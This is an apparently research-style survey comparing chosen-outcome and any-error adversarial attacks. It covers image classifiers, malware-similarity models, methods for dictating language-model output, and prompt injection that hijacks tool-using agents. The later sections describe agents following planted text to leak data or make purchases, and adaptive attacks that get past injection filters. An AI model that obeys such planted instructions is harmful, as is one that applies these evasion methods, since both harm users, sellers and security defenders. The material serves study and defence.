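Liu and colleagues had already found that attacking several substitutes at once made a large proportion of chosen labels carry over. Later methods improved results with a single substitute, but they work much better between some designs than others. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, built targeted attacks against ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image. Depending on the method, the chosen label carried over to DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 45 to 80 percent of the time. For four transformers, which compare different parts of an image with each other, the average was only 3 to 16 percent.

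Untargeted attacks on the same four types of transformer do much better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these attacks, crafted on ResNet-50, including a strong one called GRA. The table compares GRA with the targeted method that had the highest average in the 2024 study and with one that uses the 2025 block technique.

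| Transformer | Any error (GRA) | Chosen label, 2024 | Chosen label, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 70.9% | 24.1% | 28.8% |
| ViT | 46.3% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| PiT | 61.9% | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| Visformer | 72.9% | 24.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | 63.0% | 16.2% | 20.9% |

The results in all three columns come from the same 1,000 photographs, with changes limited to 16 brightness levels per pixel, though the image sizes differ and the exact versions of the models may too. The targeted attacks ran for many more steps than GRA, so the gap isn't due to a lack of steps. But the choice of method matters a lot for untargeted attacks too. A basic one had an average success rate of 12 percent on these transformers, lower than the best targeted attacks.

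The gap can be much smaller for a particular model. Zeng and colleagues combined their block technique with clean feature mixup, a method that mixes in features from other photographs during the search so that the target has to compete with them. This attack made Swin give the chosen label 54.2 percent of the time when it was built against ResNet-50. The rate rose to 60.2 percent when it was built against a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, which is only about 11 points below GRA's success rate for causing any error.

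*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found more generally that models trained to resist attack make better substitutes, whether the target is a convolutional network or a transformer. Such training discourages a model from relying on fragile patterns, so the perturbations that still fool it may depend less on its quirks. A developer who publishes a well-defended model may therefore give adversaries a better tool for attacking other models.

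Untargeted transfer has been improving too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.5 percent from ResNet-50 to the same four types of transformer, presumably counting any error as a success. The Swin result is therefore not enough to conclude that the gap is closing in general.

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) appears to find the opposite, reporting that a standard attack transferred 75 percent of the time when targeted and 46 percent when untargeted. However, the paper never defines success for a targeted attack. If any wrong label counted, the figures show only that aiming at a label caused more errors, which is quite possible. This reading seems likely because the paper also reports transfer rates of 93 to 94 percent for several other targeted attacks, far above the rates found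 in studies that count only the chosen label. The results for the untargeted attack are also inconsistent, since a table gives its average as 46 percent but the text gives its range across networks as 75 to 92 percent. The paper is therefore weak evidence that chosen labels transfer more easily.

### Fooling systems that compare program code

A similar gap appears outside images. Security analysts use learned models to judge whether two functions (pieces of compiled code) came from the same source code, which helps them find copied software, known vulnerabilities and malware. In *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023) attacked three such models, SAFE, GMN and Gemini (unrelated to Google's language models). Each model gives a pair of functions a similarity score of up to 1.

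An untargeted attack succeeds if the modified function scores 0.5 or below against its original, which could hide a copied function. A targeted attack succeeds if the modified function scores at least 0.8 against a different, chosen function, which could disguise malicious code as harmless. Both attacks add instructions in branches that the program never runs, so the function still does the same thing. The adversary sees only the scores. At each step, the attack tries many combinations of instruction and position and usually keeps the one that helps most, adding at most 60 instructions in total.

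| System | Success, any mismatch | Instructions added | Success, chosen match | Instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 11.4 | 28% | 44.0 |
| GMN | 92% | 4.1 | 60% | 28.1 |
| SAFE | 91% | 7.6 | 61% | 25.2 |

Making a function match a chosen one took about three to seven times as many added instructions as making it look unlike itself, and still succeeded less often. The instruction counts cover only successful attacks, so they leave out the hardest cases. Capozzi and colleagues also tested 63 functions from the Mirai malware. On average, successful attacks added about 5 instructions to make a function look unlike itself and about 30 to make it look like a chosen harmless one.

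The threshold for targeted attacks was harder to reach, though. The average score was 0.79 for matching pairs and 0.37 for non-matching pairs. A targeted attack had to make two unrelated functions look as similar as a typical matching pair, while an untargeted attack could succeed well before the function looked as different as a typical unrelated one. A lower threshold for targeted attacks would have reduced the gap. The choice of target also mattered. When the two functions were of similar length, the targeted success rate rose from 61 to 83 percent against SAFE but fell against the other two models.

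This gap remains even when the adversary can see inside the model. Capozzi and colleagues also ran a white-box attack, which calculates an ideal change to the numbers that represent a function and then looks for real instructions that come close to it. Its best targeted success rates were 22 to 38 percent, depending on the model, compared with 40 to 88 percent for untargeted attacks. Without the requirement that the result correspond to real code, targeted attacks succeeded 86 to 99.8 percent of the time and untargeted ones 97 to 100 percent. So most of the difference in success rates came from having to produce valid code. An adversary who can change only certain parts of an input may struggle to cause a chosen error even with full knowledge of the model.

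### Commercial services and physical objects

An attack on a commercial service has to work on an unknown model, despite any processing the company applies to the model's inputs and outputs. Zeng and colleagues tried 100 altered photographs on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels for each image. The table compares their results with the average for four open classifiers. The substitute in all the attacks was the ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations.

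| Targeted attack | Open classifiers | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, a standard method | 46.0% | 6% |
| Logit with the block technique | 55.9% | 11% |
| Clean feature mixup | 64.9% | 26% |
| Clean feature mixup with the block technique | 71.2% | 47% |

Every method had a lower success rate on Google's service, even though the test there was easier in one respect, since the chosen label or one with a similar meaning could appear anywhere in the list. But the best method succeeded nearly half the time without querying the service while building the images. Results from weaker attacks would have made the service look much safer than it was.

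Attacks on physical objects face another obstacle, because the adversary controls the object but not the image that reaches the model. Lighting changes the object's colours, distance blurs fine detail, and the camera's angle distorts its shape. These changes can weaken a perturbation much as moving it to another model does, so the altered object may still cause an error but not the chosen one. Similarly, when the patches described earlier were tested on Waymo's driving images, one model still made many errors but rarely the chosen one, which was to miss the object.

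Adversaries can compensate by designing a pattern to work across many simulated views. They can also make larger changes, since a sticker on a road sign doesn't have to be invisible. Limits on pixel changes in image files are therefore a poor guide to how large a physical attack can be.

A camera also takes many pictures, and the rule for combining them can make a chosen error easier to cause than a failure of recognition. Suppose a face recognition lock opens if any one of 20 frames matches an authorised person. If an impostor's printed glasses work in only 5 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, the lock opens about 64 percent of the time. Someone trying to avoid a watch list has to go unrecognised in every frame. Even if their glasses work in 95 percent of frames, they get past all 20 only about 36 percent of the time. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring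 ones show nearly the same view, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the chosen error can still be easier to cause.

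## How much of a language model's output an adversary can dictate

The image classifiers in these experiments had at most 1,000 labels. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible outputs of one token, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. Making it write one exact passage is therefore far harder than making it write some bad answer, and many goals an adversary might have fall between the two in difficulty.

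### Counting a goal in bits

Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, so choosing one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits. Choosing 100 such tokens takes about 1,560 bits, whereas choosing one of 1,000 image labels takes only about 10.

A goal that many different answers would satisfy takes fewer bits. If the model already meets a goal $G$ with probability $P(G)$, the adversary has to supply roughly

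$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(G)}$$

bits. Suppose a model gets one in ten questions of some kind wrong. An adversary who wants any wrong answer needs about 3 bits. If one answer in a million recommends a certain company, getting a recommendation in any wording takes about 20 bits. That is still within reach of luck, since someone who asked a few million times would probably see it. Nobody will ever see a particular string of 100 random tokens that way.

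Ordinary prose takes fewer bits to dictate than random tokens because the model can partly predict it. If the model typically gives each token of a passage a probability of one in eight, dictating the passage takes 3 bits per token, or 300 bits for 100 tokens. This is still 15 times as many bits as the recommendation takes.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between goals. String elicitation requires the model to produce an exact text, while rubric elicitation accepts any answer that another model judges to fit a written description.

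The number of possible prompts also limits which outputs an adversary can force. If a model always writes its most likely next token, each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of 100 tokens as prompts of 99 tokens, so those prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the strings, however good the adversary's search is. To be able to force every string of a given length, an adversary needs prompts of at least about that length.

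### Fort's scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how many bits of input an adversary needs in practice to dictate a language model's output. In most of the experiments, the adversary could directly change the $d$ numbers in a token's embedding, which the paper calls activations, by any amount, instead of changing the text.

Each trial used a random context and a random target string, both drawn evenly from the vocabulary. The adversary controlled the activations of the first $a$ tokens. Over 300 steps, a search adjusted them to make the target string more likely, and Fort recorded how well the model then predicted it. Success was nearly certain for short targets and fell as they got longer. Fort defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which the success rate fell to 50 percent, and found that it grew in proportion to $a$:

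$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens the adversary can dictate for each input token whose activations they control. It was about 120 to 130 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters.

The law also held when Fort weakened the adversary in other ways. When the adversary could change only half of the numbers for each token, the controllable length halved. When one set of changes had to produce eight different targets in eight different contexts, each target could be only about an eighth as long.

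To convert $\kappa$ into bits, Fort counted each activation number as $p = 16$ bits, the precision at which the models stored it. The cost in input bits per output bit is then

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. In Pythia-70M, each token has 512 activation numbers, which makes 8,192 bits. They controlled 24.2 output tokens, or about 378 bits, so each output bit cost 21.7 input bits.

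| Model | Activation numbers per token | Output tokens controlled per input token | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |

The number of bits required stayed between 15 and 25 across the Pythia models, although the largest has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. But Phi-1 required three times as many bits as Pythia-1.4B, even though both have the same number of activation values per token, so that number isn't the only factor.

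Fort thinks these results support the idea that adversarial attacks work because the input the adversary controls has more dimensions than the output it is trying to dictate. An ImageNet photograph, for example, has about 150,000 colour values but only 1,000 possible labels. The linear law fits this idea, but it would also follow from any theory in which a list of numbers can carry only a limited amount of information.

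Fort also tested an adversary who could only replace tokens. In Pythia-70M, Fort searched the first tokens of a 40-token context one position at a time, trying the whole vocabulary and keeping the best replacement. It took about 12 replaced tokens to force one output token half of the time, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. That averages about 8 input tokens per output token, whereas an adversary who could change activations needed about 1/24 of one token's activations per output token.

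At these rates, forcing 100 output tokens would take replacing about 800 tokens or changing the activations of about 4. These figures are calculated from the rates, since Fort didn't try to force more than four tokens by replacement.

Replacing tokens was more efficient per bit, taking about 8 input bits per output bit, while changing activations took about 22. Fort suggests this is because the model learned from tokens, not arbitrary lists of numbers. Changing activations is still stronger overall, because each token's activations hold 525 times as many bits as the choice of a token. Fort describes the tokenizer as a powerful defence because it leaves the adversary so little to adjust.

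The controllable lengths are uncertain because Fort defines success in the text as producing the whole target but labels the graphs as showing the fraction of target tokens the model got right. If the labels are correct, a success rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that the model produced half of the strings in full.

### Later tests on larger models

Fort's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by late 2026 standards. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They placed a single vector (a list of numbers) in front of a text and adjusted the vector until the model predicted more than 99 percent of the text's tokens correctly. The table shows the longest texts for which this worked.

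| Model | Text from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

For Pythia-1.4B, the figure for random words is close to Fort's 128 random tokens. For Pythia-160M, it is nearly twice Fort's, perhaps because many words span several tokens and the later tokens in a word are easier to guess. One vector controlled more than twice as many tokens of random words in Llama-3.2-1B as in Pythia-1.4B, though both models use vectors of the same size. So Fort's range of 15 to 25 bits applies to one family of older models, and newer models can be easier to control. Kuratov and colleagues attribute the difference to better training and design.

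The length of the text mattered less than how hard it was for the model to predict. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector supplied about 4,900 bits of information about the book text and 4,500 about the random words, although the book text was twice as long. The model would have predicted some of the book's tokens without the vector.

The number of tokens the model reproduced also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one.

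However, a model can meet the 99 percent threshold and still fail to reproduce the text in normal use. In the test, the model predicted each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. In normal use, it continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,568 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The model predicted 99.96 percent of the tokens correctly when given the right ones before them, but only about 40 percent when it wrote freely.

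Tarasov and colleagues therefore built up the target one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer get every token right. With this method, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B write an average of 1,438 tokens of book text without error, and made Qwen3-8B write 774. A change to the search raised the Llama average to about 1,700. All these numbers are lower limits, because a better search might exceed them.

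They also found that a model cannot otherwise use the text that such a vector encodes. Putting a vector that encodes a question before the question itself lowered Llama's score on a multiple-choice test of everyday situations from 62 to 41 percent. On another test, where models had to write their answers, adding such a vector left almost no usable answers, though adding a random vector did little harm. An adversary who can force a model to output one long string this way does not thereby control how it responds to other requests.

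### Which outputs are within reach

Control engineers describe a machine by the set of states that an operator can steer it into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply this idea to text prompts. Given a fixed text $x_0$, the reachable set for prompts of up to $k$ tokens is

$$R_k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some prompt } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ makes the model write } y \text{ after } u + x_0 \,\}$$

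"What's the Magic Word?" took fixed texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that would make the model produce the target when placed before the text. When the target was the token that really came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time in all three models tested. This was the easiest goal, since the model often gives that token a high probability even without the added prompt. For targets among the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, the success rate was at least 85 percent. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, it was 46 percent in Falcon-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

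The last figure is similar to Fort's result, in which about 12 tokens forced a random target half the time in a model with a hundredth as many parameters. The searches and set-ups differed, but the similarity hints that arbitrary tokens aren't much easier to force by search in larger models.

A prompt of four tokens or fewer could sometimes turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. Among the random targets that Bhargava and colleagues reached, prompt length was almost unrelated to the token's initial probability. A developer therefore can't rule out an output just because the model gives it a very low probability. The experiments covered only single output tokens, though, and a target that the search missed may still be reachable.

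Bhargava and colleagues also proved that a prompt of limited length cannot produce some outputs from a single attention layer, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. The layer's output is a sum of contributions from the prompt and from the fixed text. A prompt of $k$ tokens can offset at most $k\gamma$ of the fixed text's contribution, where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of a prompt token's vector. If the fixed text pushes the output more than $k\gamma$ away from the target, no prompt of that length can produce the target. Longer prompts can offset more, so the set of unreachable outputs shrinks as $k$ grows.

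Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove something that sounds like the opposite: for almost any setting of its weights, a transformer like GPT can produce every possible output from some input. In this design, a layer takes a vector $x$ and returns

$$x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales the vector to a standard size and $f$ is the layer's calculation. Because $f$ only receives rescaled vectors, its output stays within fixed limits, but $x$ itself can be as large as the adversary likes. A one-dimensional version shows why this matters. If $f$ varies smoothly and always lies between −5 and 5, then $x + f$ passes through every number as $x$ goes from very negative to very positive. Jiang and Haghtalab use topology to extend this to many dimensions.

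The two proofs are compatible because Jiang and Haghtalab let the adversary set every input vector to any value, while Bhargava and colleagues fix part of the input and limit the size of the rest. Jiang and Haghtalab's result means that even after safety training, some vectors would still produce any given output. But those vectors may not match any text, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could find them.

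Setting the probability of every possible next token is harder still. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tried to make models of up to 8 billion parameters produce chosen sets of probabilities. Prompts made of freely adjusted vectors generally got closer than prompts made of real tokens, but even they couldn't reach some targets. Targets that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, or spread it almost evenly, were easier to match than those in between. Some targets are unreachable partly because a model's last step calculates all its scores from one fairly short vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, 2,048 numbers determine the scores of 128,256 tokens, so most combinations of scores are impossible. An adversary who wants a particular text usually doesn't need this much control, because the right token only has to score highest at each step.

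### Images and retrieved documents

Users of commercial models can normally send only text or files, not activations. But Fort points out that some systems let outside material into the model as activations. Models that accept images often use an encoder to turn a picture into vectors and insert them among the vectors for the text. Some systems that look up documents do the same with the passages they find, but those that paste the passages in as text don't have this weakness.

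In a model the size of Pythia-70M, an adversary who adds one token of text chooses from about 50,000 vectors, which is about 16 bits of choice, while an adversary who could add any vector would have 8,192 bits. Effective adversarial images are also easier to find than effective adversarial text, because the adversary can change each pixel slightly and follow the gradient, whereas there are no intermediate values between tokens.

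These figures probably overstate what an adversary can do with a picture, because the adversary chooses the pixels, not the vectors the encoder makes from them. The encoder may be unable to produce the vector required for the attack, and a limit on visible changes would restrict the adversary further. Fort's experiments had no such limit and used no images.

The altered activations don't have to come right before the output the adversary wants to dictate. In Pythia-70M, putting up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference. With about 2,000 tokens in between, an adversary who altered one token's activations could still control about 8 output tokens.

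### Simply asking

The main objection to this measure of control is that a model trained to follow instructions will often write a sentence when asked. Asking it to repeat a 100-token passage takes slightly more than 100 tokens, compared with about 800 at Fort's rate for token replacement. The request's length is close to the minimum set by counting, and the method requires no search or access to the model's weights. Fort's Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, so the experiments provide little evidence about this method.

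Li and colleagues found the same shortcut when they trained one language model to write prompts that make another produce a given text. Some training runs converged on prompts that told the target model to repeat the text. The researchers had to penalise prompts similar to earlier ones to get any other kind.

Plain language also worked better than numerical search for broad goals. On a set of harmful requests, Li and colleagues' prompts succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B and 98 percent of the time against a version of Llama 3.3 70B. A standard numerical search succeeded much less often, and such searches often produce gibberish, which is easier to detect. Li and colleagues' method first looks for an answer that fits the description, then for a prompt that leads to that answer. This lets an adversary choose an answer that the model gives readily, which isn't possible when the adversary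 needs exact words.

For such models, the number of bits is therefore often not the main obstacle. An adversary can easily dictate a harmless sentence of 100 tokens, or 1,560 bits, but may struggle to get a harmful answer that needs only 20 bits because the model refuses. The adversary also learns nothing new from copying, since they supplied the words. Copying matters when someone else relies on the output, for instance when a company's chatbot appears to make a promise or when software carries out what the model writes.

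Asking works less well for properties that the adversary can't spell out word by word. They can still correct the model during a conversation, which *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes as a feedback loop in which each answer changes the next input. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested such loops by asking small models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the model was told its score and the target score.

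Without examples, none of the three models in the main test could cover the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The models often overshot, turning a story that was too formal into one that was too informal. Larger models were easier to control, but without examples even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random. Gemma3-4B did much better at writing strings of a requested length, so success depends heavily on what the adversary asks for. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the strongest current models, which may well do better on formality.

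## Derailing an agent and taking control of it

A language model connected to tools will usually take actions when asked, just as it writes text when asked. An adversary who wants a particular action from such an agent can therefore write an instruction and leave it where the agent will read it. This changes how much harder it is to cause a chosen failure than to cause any failure, because the chosen one may no longer require a search for a rare input.

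### How text becomes an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that is saved in a file. The model reads the request and calls a tool that opens the file. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the file's text to the model's input. The model then reads this longer input and chooses its next action, such as a payment, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the action at step $t$ as

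$$a_t = \mathcal{A}(x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

where $x$ is the user's request, each $o$ is something the agent has observed, and each $a$ is an action it has taken.

The model receives the request and the file as a single sequence of text. The agent can't ignore the file, because it needs the amount and the account number. If someone has added a sentence to the file telling the agent to send money elsewhere, the model can't reliably recognise that sentence as data rather than an instruction. Researchers call this attack prompt injection. The attacker only needs access to something the agent will read, such as an email, a product review or a comment, and not to the model or the user's request.

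The user's task may then fail, the agent may start the adversary's task, and it may complete that task. These outcomes can occur in several combinations. An agent might pay the user's bill and also send money to the adversary, or it might open the wrong payment page and make neither payment.

### Failures that would have happened anyway

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that use simulated email, Slack, travel-booking and banking tools. It has 97 user tasks and 27 adversary goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. Ordinary code checks the results, because planted text might also fool a language model acting as judge.

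They report the share of tasks that an agent completes without an attack ($U_{\text{benign}}$), the share of cases in which it completes the user's task under attack and without harmful side effects ($U_{\text{attack}}$), and the share in which the adversary's goal is met, which is the targeted success rate. The untargeted success rate is $1 - U_{\text{attack}}$. This counts every failure, including those that would have happened without an attack, so the loss that the attack causes is better measured by

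$$U_{\text{benign}} - U_{\text{attack}}$$

The table gives the results for six of the ten models.

| Model | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack | Loss (points) | Adversary's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.3 | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | −0.8 | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 16.2 | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 14.2 | 11.3% |
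| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 18.9 | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 27.0 | 33.9% |

The untargeted attack success rate against Command-R+ was 75 percent, but the model failed almost exactly as often when nobody attacked it. Debenedetti and colleagues report that attacks reduced task success by 10 to 25 percentage points for most models. Five of the ten models fall within that range, while three weak models lost less than 2 points.

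According to the paper's introduction, attacks succeed against the best agents in less than 25 percent of cases. In its full results, the success rates are higher against the two agents that did best without an attack, at 34 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48 percent for GPT-4o.

The adversary achieved its goal against GPT-4o in 48 percent of cases, but the agent's success rate on the user's tasks fell by only 19 points. By the paper's definition, a case can't count as a success for the user if the agent carries out the planted task. If the checks always followed this definition, GPT-4o must have obeyed the planted text in the great majority of the cases it would have failed anyway, which seems unlikely. The checks more likely counted many user tasks as successes when the agent had also completed the adversary's task.

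The adversary's success also depended on the goal. With GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92 percent of the time, perhaps because the adversary controlled much of the text the agent read there. The adversary never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the adversary. The agent often did only one of the two.

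Debenedetti and colleagues also planted text meant only to make the agent stop working. None of these texts derailed the agent more often than the targeted attack did, so an adversary who only wanted the agent to fail would have done at least as well by giving it a different task. Similarly, targeted searches often find more errors in image classifiers than untargeted searches do.

### Starting the adversary's task and finishing it

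*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how often agents started the adversary's task and how often they finished it. The agents worked on working copies of GitLab, a site for sharing code, and of a forum like Reddit. The adversary could do only what an ordinary user can, such as posting a comment. The 21 adversary goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining the goals with different user tasks and ways of presenting the adversary's instruction gave 84 cases. A language model judged whether the agent had started the adversary's task, and fixed rules checked whether it had finished.

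| Agent | Started adversary's task | Completed it | User's task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a warning about planted text | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with web pages marked as low priority | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

Across the agents tested, 17 to 86 percent of attacks got the agent to start following the attacker's instructions, but only 0 to 17 percent achieved the attacker's goal. The completion figures rest on very few cases. Of 84 attacks, 3.6 percent is 3 and 16.7 percent is 14. The two measures are easy to confuse. For example, *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites 16 to 86 percent as WASP's attack success rates without saying that this range includes agents that started but didn't finish.

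Evtimov and colleagues examined GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where attacks failed. In nearly half of the cases they examined, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the adversary, but it then often made a mistake or went back to the user's task. In one case, the adversary derailed the agent without gaining control of it. The user had asked the agent to comment on an issue, but it followed the planted text to the account settings, lost track of what it was supposed to do there, and then couldn't find the original issue.

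GPT-4o-mini may be a more extreme example, since it completed none of the adversary's tasks and only 30 percent of the user's. But it completed 75 percent of the user's tasks under attack when it ran in a different program. Without results for the same easy tasks without an attack, it is unclear how many of its failures the planted text caused.

Evtimov and colleagues call this protection "security through incompetence". The agents were weak by current standards. Those tested on a standard set of ordinary tasks from the same two sites completed between 2 and 21 percent of them.

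### When control is more common than disruption

Newer agents are more capable, and in some tests adversaries now take control of them more often than they disrupt the user's task. Wang and colleagues' StakeBench tests two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, in an online shop, with each running on either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In its main condition, the adversary can write only what a reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions.

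| Agent and model | Adversary's goal met | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% |

If any wrong action counts as an error, causing some error is never harder than causing a chosen one. But StakeBench counts only damage to the user's task as disruption, so an attack that makes an agent reveal the user's address does not count if the agent still buys what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism". A user who checks only whether the order arrived would not notice the leak.

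The rates of success and disruption depended on whom the attack harmed. Attacks that harmed the user, for instance through unwanted purchases or leaked personal details, succeeded about 50 percent of the time and disrupted the user's task about 19 percent of the time. Attacks that harmed sellers, for instance through distorted reviews or cancelled orders, succeeded 57 to 60 percent of the time and disrupted the task 35 to 39 percent of the time. Attacks on users were harder for users to detect because they disrupted the task less often.

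The adversary's control also depends on how well the planted goal fits the user's request. Wang and colleagues tested this with attacks that try to make the agent buy a particular product. When the user wanted that kind of product, the attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time on BrowserUse and 79 percent on NanoBrowser. When the user wanted a different kind, success fell to 31 and 28 percent. When the planted goal wasn't a purchase and was unrelated to the request, the attacks disrupted the user's task more often than they achieved the planted goal. BrowserUse carried out the planted goal in 6 percent of runs, while the user's task was disrupted in 28 percent. For NanoBrowser, the figures were 28 and 49 percent.

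*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found a similar effect with malicious goals hidden in an agent's stored memory. Depending on the model, agents attempted or performed 60 to 89 percent of goals close to the user's task but only 6 to 17 percent of distant ones. These figures include failed attempts, so they overstate how often the attacks succeeded.

Agents that work with files and commands follow planted instructions too. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested 19 models on tasks such as fixing and deploying software. A language model judged that the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions in 19.6 percent of runs on average, with rates for individual models from 3.2 to 41.9 percent. Automatic checks found the effects the adversary wanted in an average of 15.4 percent of runs. These two averages are much closer together than the rates for starting and finishing in WASP, though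 the tasks and models differ. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 percent of runs.

### Adversaries who adapt

Many tests use the same planted text against every agent, whereas a real adversary can rewrite text that fails. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such an adversary to AgentDojo. A language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds. Its only feedback is how many times each version worked, and it has no information about which defence the agent uses. The table compares the original fixed text with the adapted text for four defences on GPT-4o-mini.

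| Defence | What it does | Fixed text | Adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes planted instructions from text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looked like a perfect defence when tested with the fixed text, yet the adversary needed very little information to get past it. Adaptation also helped more on some models than on others. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the success rate against PIGuard to only 4.6 percent. A low success rate may also reflect the model more than the defence. With no defence, the fixed text succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time, so any defence tested on that model with the fixed text would have looked excellent.

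Vague requests gave the adversary more control. Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of request. Some spell everything out, such as changing an address to one the user gives. Others leave some details to outside material, such as paying a bill in a file. The most open requests leave the choice of action itself to that material, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With fixed text and no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 88 percent of the time for the most open requests, compared with 64 and 43 percent for the other two kinds.

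This difference remained with PIGuard in place. Adapted text got past the filter 54 percent of the time when the request left the action open and 17 percent when the request was fully specified. PIGuard checks for text that resembles an instruction, but a malicious entry on a to-do list can look like any other entry. As in StakeBench, the adversary did best when the planted goal looked like part of the user's task.

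Defending an agent against being controlled can also make it easier to derail. Even with no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed material the agents needed. In the original AgentDojo experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues tried a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged planted text. It cut the adversary's success against GPT-4o from 48 percent to about 8 percent, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 50 to 21 percent. The detector would have helped an adversary who only wanted to stop the agent. Developers can avoid relying on detection by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions, though this also has drawbacks.

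### How capability affects control

An adversary gets the chosen action only if the agent reaches the planted text, starts on the planted task and finishes it:

$$P(\text{control}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{start} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{finish} \mid \text{start})$$

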